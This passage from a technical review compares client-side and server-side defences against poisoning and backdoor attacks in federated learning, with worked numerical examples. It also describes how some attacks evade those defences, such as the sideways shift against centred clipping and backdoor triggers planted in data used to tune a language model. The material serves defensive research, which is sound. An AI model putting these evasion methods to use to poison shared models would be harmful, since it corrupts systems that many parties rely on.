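Suppose a model outputs the product of two parameters, $z = ab$, and the correct output is 2. Both $a = 4$, $b = 0.5$ and $a = b = \sqrt2$ give this output. If an attacker adds 0.1 to $b$, the output rises by 0.4 in the first case and by 0.14 in the second. The penalty $\lambda(a^2 + b^2)$ is about four times as large in the first case, so training pushes the parameters towards the second.

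An exact penalty needs a separate gradient for each of the model's outputs, so a hundred classes require a hundred gradients per batch. HMSDFL multiplies the outputs by a random vector and takes a single gradient of the result, which gives the right penalty on average. A simpler version, MSDFL, penalises only the probability of the correct class. Guo and colleagues found that this slowed learning slightly, because the model then learns the right class more slowly than it rules out the wrong ones.

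They tested both methods with 50 clients, up to a fifth of them malicious. With plain averaging and IID data on CIFAR-10, HMSDFL raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* and by 3.3 points under Fang and colleagues' attack. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the more consistent direction of Fang and colleagues' attack. Without attackers, HMSDFL did better than plain averaging on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. It may help the clients' models tolerate their differences from one another, which are also shifts in the parameters. Neither method helped when an attack had already ruined the model completely.

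The paper also reports that the methods reduce the model's instability under attack by up to 99.93%. This figure measures the size of the Jacobian, which the clients minimise directly, so it shows that the penalty works but doesn't show that the model is safer. A model can shrink its Jacobian by making all its outputs smaller, and then a smaller shift in those outputs is enough to change its answer.

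Guo and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, in which malicious clients follow *A Little Is Enough* while keeping their models' Jacobian small. The defence held up well, which is not surprising because HMSDFL does not check anyone's Jacobian. Attackers therefore gain nothing by keeping theirs small, and may even make the global model more stable. A harder test would use attackers who increase the Jacobian or look for shifts the model is still sensitive to.

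HMSDFL may also prolong the damage it fails to prevent. A model whose outputs react weakly to its parameters has a flatter loss, so honest training corrects an AEP more slowly. Suppose the two-parameter model has the loss $\tfrac12(z-2)^2$ and an attack shifts its parameters by 0.1 in the most sensitive direction. The output is then off by 0.4 at $a = 4$, $b = 0.5$ and by only 0.2 at $a = b = \sqrt2$. After twenty honest steps with a learning rate of 0.01, about 3% of the shift remains in the first case and 44% in the second, so the errors are 0.01 and 0.09. Guo and colleagues studied untargeted attacks and did not measure how fast damage fades once an attack stops, so HMSDFL's benefit against a lasting backdoor is an open question. LeadFL, if it works by raising the curvature, has the opposite effect on the loss, so the benefits of the two methods may not add up.

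### What the defences cost the clients

| Defence | Additional work | Additional memory |
|---|---|---|
| FL-WBC | one random number and one comparison per parameter in each step | two earlier versions of the model |
| LeadFL | an estimate of the curvature and its penalty | depends on the estimate |
| FedDefender | a second gradient per batch, a search for similar images, distillation | the disturbed model, the global model and a small classifier |
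| FLIP | a search for triggers, then training on stamped images | the recovered patterns |
| HMSDFL | at least one more gradient per batch, and the gradient of the penalty | one gradient per random vector |

FL-WBC needs by far the fewest resources. Its two extra copies of the model take about 13 megabytes for the digit-reading network. For a language model with seven billion parameters, they would take 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is too much for a phone, but clients that tune only a small part of the model would need to copy only that part.

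Guo and colleagues estimate that HMSDFL adds one backward pass per batch when it uses one random vector. This estimate is optimistic, because the client also has to differentiate the penalty, which is itself made of gradients. FLIP's search can take more computation than any other step, since ten classes give 90 pairs of a true and a false label.

The operator must also choose how strongly each method acts. Guo and colleagues found that a large $\lambda$ prevents the model from learning and a small one gives no protection. They suggest trying three widely spaced values and then five closer ones, each of which requires a full training run. More importantly, the best $\lambda$ depends on the attack, and an operator cannot measure accuracy under an attack that has not happened yet. The same is true of $s$ in FL-WBC.

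### If only some honest clients take part

Malicious clients will not run a defence, and some honest ones may not either. Guo and colleagues assume that most clients are honest and willing to protect themselves. They suggest that clients with weak hardware use fewer random vectors or train normally, but they do not test such a mix of clients.

Because the server averages the local models, partial adoption of a defence slows the repair without preventing it, as long as the attackers stay away long enough. Suppose the defence removes the whole AEP from a client's local model, and the other clients remove none. If every client adopts the defence, the AEP is gone after one round. If half the clients in each round do, half of it remains after one round and 3% after five. If one client in ten does, 59% remains after five rounds. For FL-WBC, the standard deviation of the noise in the average is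 proportional to the square root of the share of clients that adopt it, so with half the clients it is still 71% as large as with all of them.

A client that adopts a defence alone does all the extra computation the defence requires, but the global model it gets back is almost the same as it would have been without the defence. A company with a keyboard app can solve this by building the defence into the app, so that every unmodified phone runs it. Hospitals in a federation have to agree to use the defence, and a hospital with old computers has a reason to refuse the extra computation.

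Honest clients can also unknowingly sustain a backdoor. If a client collects its training examples from the public, as a company that tunes a language model on its users' conversations might, a malicious user can plant examples that contain a trigger. The client then follows the protocol exactly, but its gradients pull the model towards the backdoor in every round. FL-WBC's noise would have to counteract the client's own training, and more than half the clients may hold such data even if none is malicious.

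## Do client-side and server-side defences work better together?

FL-WBC can remove damage that is already in the global model, and a robust aggregation rule can limit how far one malicious update moves that model, but neither can do both. Combining them is worth the overhead only if it works better than either defence alone. Testing this takes three runs: the server's rule with ordinary clients, the client-side defence with plain averaging, and the two together. *Decoding FL Defenses* found that most defences act on the server before it combines the updates, which leaves few combinations to compare.

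### The median with FL-WBC

Sun and colleagues ran the coordinate-wise median and FL-WBC together in their usual setting, with five malicious clients among the ten in each adversarial round and one wrongly labelled image. The combination removed the attack's effect within one round on IID data and five rounds on non-IID data, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 7%. The median alone had not removed the effect after ten rounds. They conclude that FL-WBC complements robust aggregation.

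The experiment shows that FL-WBC helps a server that uses the median, but not that clients already using FL-WBC gain anything from the median, since FL-WBC with plain averaging was about as fast and lost less than 5% of accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the median protects no better than the mean when half of the clients in a round are malicious.

Two or three attackers who send very long updates would make a better test of the combined defences, but the experiment with both defences had no such attackers. The median would block the long updates, which FL-WBC's noise is too weak to undo, and FL-WBC could clear any smaller shift that got through.

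### FedDefender with five robust rules

Park and colleagues tested FedDefender, in which clients practise on wrong labels, with plain averaging and with five robust rules. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, the clients' data were non-IID, and the server sampled ten clients in each of 100 rounds. When the attackers swapped labels on CIFAR-10, FedDefender raised accuracy with all six aggregation methods, for example from 73.1% to 81.9% with Multi-Krum. It also improved results with all six against the three subtler attacks they tried.

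Adding a robust rule to FedDefender was less reliable. The table compares some combinations with their parts. For FL-WBC, the last three columns give the number of rounds until the model recovered, so lower is better. For FedDefender, they give percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last five rounds. "Client part alone" means the client-side defence with plain averaging. The ResidualBase rule weights each client's value for a parameter by how well it fits the other clients' values.

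| Combination | Attack | Attacker share | Server part alone | Client part alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, FL-WBC | one wrong label, IID | half of an adversarial round | over 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Median, FL-WBC | one wrong label, non-IID | half of an adversarial round | over 10 | up to 5 | up to 5 |
| Multi-Krum, FedDefender | swapped labels | 20% of all clients | 73.1 | 78.2 | 81.9 |
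| Median, FedDefender | swapped labels | 20% of all clients | 62.0 | 78.2 | 73.0 |
| Median, FedDefender | Min-Max | 20% of all clients | 74.7 | 68.8 | 81.9 |
| Trimmed mean, FedDefender | Fang and colleagues | 20% of all clients | 64.5 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| Trimmed mean, FedDefender | Baruch and colleagues | 20% of all clients | 39.2 | 79.7 | 42.9 |
| Multi-Krum, FedDefender | Baruch and colleagues | 20% of all clients | 41.5 | 79.7 | 46.3 |
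| ResidualBase, FedDefender | Baruch and colleagues | 20% of all clients | 74.5 | 79.7 | 83.2 |

On CIFAR-10, combining FedDefender with a server-side rule beat both defences used alone in 12 of the 20 pairings of five rules and four attacks. It did so with all five rules under Min-Max, but only with ResidualBase under Baruch and colleagues' attack. Under that attack, FedDefender with the trimmed mean was 37 points worse than FedDefender with plain averaging. On CIFAR-100, ResidualBase was again the only rule that added anything under Baruch and colleagues' attack, though the combinations differed by less than three points.

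A rule that fails can do harm by discarding honest clients. The malicious updates in Baruch and colleagues' attack lie close to the average, so a rule that drops outlying updates tends to drop honest ones. Suppose three of the ten clients in a round are malicious and the server discards four updates, all of them honest. The attackers' share then rises from 30% to 50%, and the remaining honest clients no longer outnumber them, however well they train. With four malicious clients among 20, a round of ten contains at least three of them 29% of the time.

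Some of this loss comes late in training. The model trained with the trimmed mean and FedDefender averaged 79.4% in its best five rounds and 42.9% in its last five. An operator who could recognise and keep the best version would lose far less by choosing the wrong rule.

When the server's aggregation rule works, it can make FedDefender more effective, because clients learn partly from the global model's predictions, which are more reliable when the model is cleaner. Park and colleagues compared clients' models with the damaged global model and with a clean one computed without the attackers. With FedDefender, the clients' predictions had an average similarity of 0.64 to the clean model's and 0.53 to the damaged model's. With ordinary distillation, the figures were 0.55 and 0.61, so those clients followed the damaged model more closely.

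Some of FedDefender's gain may come from better training on non-IID data rather than from protection against attacks. With Multi-Krum, it added 6.6 points when 10% of clients were malicious and 8.8 points when 20% were, a small change given that the number of attackers doubled.

The tests also do not cover very strong attacks, meaning attacks with many malicious clients per round. Four malicious clients can never make up half of a round of ten. The highest share that Park and colleagues tried was 25%, or five clients of 20, and all five are in the same round only 1.6% of the time. At that share, the accuracy of Multi-Krum with FedDefender fell to 78.0%.

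The client-side defence also has to suit the attack. When attackers swapped labels, FL-WBC with plain averaging reached 68.3%, slightly less than the 68.8% for plain averaging with no defence. Park and colleagues point out that FL-WBC was designed to counter backdoors.

### LeadFL and HMSDFL

When Zhu and colleagues added LeadFL to a server-side defence, the backdoor success rate often fell from above 75% to below 10%. This effect was much larger than any in Park and colleagues' tests, which covered only untargeted attacks. Zhu and colleagues' comparison measures what LeadFL adds to the server-side defence, but measuring what that defence adds to LeadFL would require a baseline of LeadFL with plain averaging.

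Guo and colleagues combined HMSDFL, which makes the model less sensitive to shifts in its parameters, with several server-side defences. The table gives the gains in percentage points on CIFAR-10 with IID data and up to 20% malicious clients.

| Server's rule | Gain under Baruch and colleagues' attack | Gain under Fang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 6.41 | 3.33 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.83 | 3.16 |
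| Median | 7.91 | 1.20 |
| Bulyan | 7.24 | 0.66 |
| FLTrust | 2.09 | 0.43 |

HMSDFL therefore improved on all of these rules. But Guo and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, plain averaging resisted both attacks better than the other four rules. Under Fang and colleagues' attack, plain averaging started higher and gained more from HMSDFL, so the two together must have beaten HMSDFL with any of the other four. Under the other attack, the trimmed mean with HMSDFL could have overtaken averaging with HMSDFL only if the trimmed mean started less than 3.4 points behind.

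Averaging is still not a safe choice, because one long update would defeat it.

HMSDFL also improved newer server-side defences. It added 6.1 points to FLCert, another defence in which several models vote, and 5.5 points to FedREDefense, which tries to reconstruct the training data behind each update and rejects the update if this fails. The gains extend from images to text. On a set of news articles with non-IID data, HMSDFL raised the trimmed mean's accuracy under Baruch and colleagues' attack from 75.4% to 79.3%.

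In *SPMC*, He et al. (2025) describe a backdoor defence with two modules that they say strengthen the system on both the client and server sides. They report strong protection with no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

### Why rules without memory fail over many rounds

The combination with the best theory behind it is also one of the simplest. Clients send a running average of their gradients, and the server clips these averages around its own last estimate. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduces this method after proving that the server cannot defend against malicious clients by looking at one round at a time.

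An aggregation rule that ignores who sent which value cannot always distinguish an attack from rare but important data. Suppose there are 100 clients, a single parameter and no attackers. Each client sends 10 with a probability of 10%, when its batch contains a rare but important example, and otherwise sends 0. The right answer is the mean, which is 1. Now suppose that 80 honest clients always send 0, so the right answer is 0, and that 20 attackers take turns so that about ten of them send 10 in each round. In both cases, the server receives about ten 10s and ninety 0s every round. The rule must return the same result in both, so it is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. The error has the same sign in every round, so it adds up.

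Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a theorem about every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the clients' names in each round. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan all belong to this group. For any such method and enough clients, there is a problem with a bowl-shaped loss on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least an amount of order

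$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}$$

however long training lasts. As before, $f/n$ is the attacker share, $\sigma^2$ the noise in one gradient and $\lambda$ the lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. The flatter the loss, the farther the attackers can push the model.

A server that follows each client over time can tell the two cases apart. After 100 rounds, every client's average is close to 1 if there is no attack, whereas with the attack the honest clients' averages are 0 and the attackers' are about 5.

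### Momentum on the clients, clipping on the server

Karimireddy and colleagues let the clients do this averaging. In every round, each honest client computes a gradient $g_i$ and sends its momentum $m_i$, which it updates as

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\, g_i + \beta\, m_i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the momentum mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients, and with $\beta = 0.99$, the last hundred or so. Noise in different rounds partly cancels, so the standard deviation of an honest client's message eventually falls to 23% of a single gradient's with $\beta = 0.9$ and to 7% with $\beta = 0.99$. In the earlier example with 12 attackers among 50 clients, the attackers could shift the median by $0.34\sigma$ while staying inside the honest spread. If the honest clients use $\beta = 0.99$, the same reasoning limits that shift to $0.024\sigma$.

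The server then combines the messages by centred clipping. It starts from a reference point $v$, normally its result from the previous round, and shortens every client's difference from $v$ to at most $\tau$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\, \min\Bigl(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v \rVert}\Bigr)$$

Suppose the clients again send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −50, the last result was 1.0, and $\tau = 0.5$. The honest clients' differences from the last result are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the server shortens the attacker's −51 to −0.5. The sum is −0.2, so the new result is $1.0 - 0.2/5 = 0.96$. If the server starts from a poor reference point such as $v = 0$, one step reaches only 0.3, and it takes four steps to reach 0.93. Momentum also helps here because it changes little between rounds, which keeps the last result close to the new one.

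Client momentum and server-side centred clipping are both needed. Even with momentum, a single very large update can corrupt a plain average. Centred clipping without momentum uses its previous result but still treats the clients as interchangeable, so the theorem applies to it too. In Karimireddy and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues' attack substantially lowered accuracy under every rule when momentum was not used, including centred clipping. Adding momentum brought centred clipping very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The tests used 25 clients, of which five were malicious in most tests and 11 in one.

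They also prove that the average squared gradient shrinks towards zero as training goes on, at a rate of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Bigl(\frac1n + \frac{f}{n}\Bigr)}$$

after $T$ rounds. Rules without memory cannot offer this. If one ignores constants, two attackers among 25 clients triple the number of rounds needed to reach a given error. The proven constant for centred clipping is 4,000, however, and with it the factor would be about 8,000 or more. The proof also covers at most 10% malicious clients, fewer than in the experiments. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve these constants.

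A more serious limit for federated learning is the assumption that the same clients are malicious in every round. If the malicious clients can change between rounds, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to stop attackers from changing identities. That suits a dozen hospitals that can all take part in every round, but among millions of phones, a client may take part only once or return with momentum from a model long out of date.

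Momentum also does nothing about an attack effect on parameters (AEP) that already lies in flat directions, so clients would still need something like FL-WBC to clear it.

### An attack on the reference point

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, built an attack for this combination. Anyone who knows the learning rate can compute the server's last result from two successive global models. The attackers place their updates near that result and add a shift at right angles to it, short enough to escape most of the clipping. With a clipping radius of 1 and 20% of clients malicious, they can move the server's next result by about 0.2 in that direction in one round, and the following round's clipping starts from the shifted point.

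Momentum makes this easier by keeping the reference point steady, so the sideways direction also changes little and the shifts add up. A check on angles would not help, since the honest average pointed farther away from the reference than the poisoned result did.

With IID data and five malicious clients among 25, the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 35% against centred clipping with $\beta = 0.99$, the setting its inventors recommend. Accuracy fell by 40% on CIFAR-100 but by only 5–7% on Fashion-MNIST. The attackers in these tests knew all the honest updates, which a real attacker usually would not, although the attack relies mainly on the public reference point.

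The choice of radius may explain part of the damage. Karimireddy and colleagues multiply the radius $\tau$ by $1 - \beta$ for this form of momentum, which would turn 0.1 into 0.001, while Özfatura and colleagues give fixed radii of 0.1 and 1. A smaller radius would limit the attackers more, but it would also slow learning from honest clients. On non-IID data, a radius of 0.1 with high momentum stopped the model from learning even without an attack.

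Özfatura and colleagues keep the combination but make the reference point harder to predict. Their server sorts the clients by how closely their momentum matches the reference, then forms small random groups that mix clients of different similarity. It clips the group averages in sequence, using each group's result as the reference point for the next. With 25 clients in groups of three, the reference changes nine times per round. This raised accuracy under all the attacks they tried, and with $\beta = 0.9$ accuracy came close to the level reached without attackers. None of those attacks targets the new procedure, so the evidence for it is about as strong as the evidence for centred clipping was before Özfatura and colleagues designed their attack on it.

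### Clients that report to the server

Clients can also help by testing the model. In BaFFLe (2020), selected clients compare the new global model's errors on their own data with those of earlier models, and the server rejects the model if enough of them object. In Siren (2021), clients raise an alarm when the global model does much worse on their data than their own model. In CrowdGuard (2022), clients inspect one another's models, including the values in the inner layers, and vote on which ones contain a backdoor.

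Client reports give the server information about data it cannot see, but malicious clients can report too. They can object to good models, which stops training, or approve bad ones. Suppose ten clients report and two of them are malicious. The server must require at least three objections to reject a model, or the two attackers could veto every one. If an attack damages the model for everyone, the eight honest clients object and the server rejects it. But if the damage affects only a rare class that two honest clients hold, only those two object, and the server accepts the model.

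This is the same problem the median has with rare classes. Clients that test only accuracy will not object to a backdoor whose trigger appears in nobody's data. CrowdGuard may catch more because it inspects the models' inner layers, but it requires clients to examine other clients' models, which can reveal private data. It therefore runs the inspection inside protected hardware.

### Noise added for privacy gives attackers more room

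Clients may also change their updates for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as adding noise for differential privacy. This noise makes honest updates vary more, and subtle attacks avoid detection by staying within that variation.

Suppose clients of the digit-reading network shorten their updates to a length of 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of its 1,663,370 parameters. The noise in each update then has a length of about 12.9. If 12 of 50 clients are attackers and shift every parameter by 0.34 standard deviations, they move the median by about 4.4, more than four times the length of an honest update before the noise. Unlike the noise, this shift is the same every round. Momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ would cut it to about 0.3, which is still large compared with an update of length 1.

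*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui et al., 2021) shows that the noise added for differential privacy invalidates many earlier guarantees for robust aggregation rules. With careful retuning, the paper still obtained reasonable accuracy with both kinds of protection. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah et al., 2023) proves that, for a given amount of data, any method must give up some accuracy to combine privacy with robustness.

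FL-WBC has a similar drawback on a smaller scale. With the settings used earlier, it adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017 to a flat parameter in each honest update. If honest updates otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise raises it to about 0.02, so attackers can shift the median about twice as far in that parameter. This wider spread works against momentum, which narrows the spread of honest updates.

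Guo and colleagues suggest, without an experiment, that HMSDFL might combine better with privacy, because a less sensitive model may need less noise. This is plausible because a client's gradient is proportional to the Jacobian that HMSDFL shrinks, so each training example moves the model less. But the useful part of the gradient shrinks too, so the signal-to-noise ratio may not improve.

### Secure aggregation hides what the server's rule needs

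Secure aggregation creates a sharper conflict because most robust rules require access to individual clients' updates, which it hides, as *SPFL* (2023) notes. FedREDefense is an extreme case because its server tries to reconstruct clients' training data, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

One compromise is to run the protocol in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. With 100 clients in ten groups of ten, the server receives ten averages and can take their median. Each update stays hidden among the ten in its group. The drawback, as with bucketing, is that five attackers in different groups would control half of the averages.

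Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation when the server uses a single step. The server sends out its reference point, each client clips its own difference from that point, and the protocol adds up the results. Malicious clients will not clip, and the server cannot see which updates are too long, so the protocol would also need a cryptographic proof from every client that its difference is within the radius. With FL-WBC, it would need a similar proof for the length of each update.
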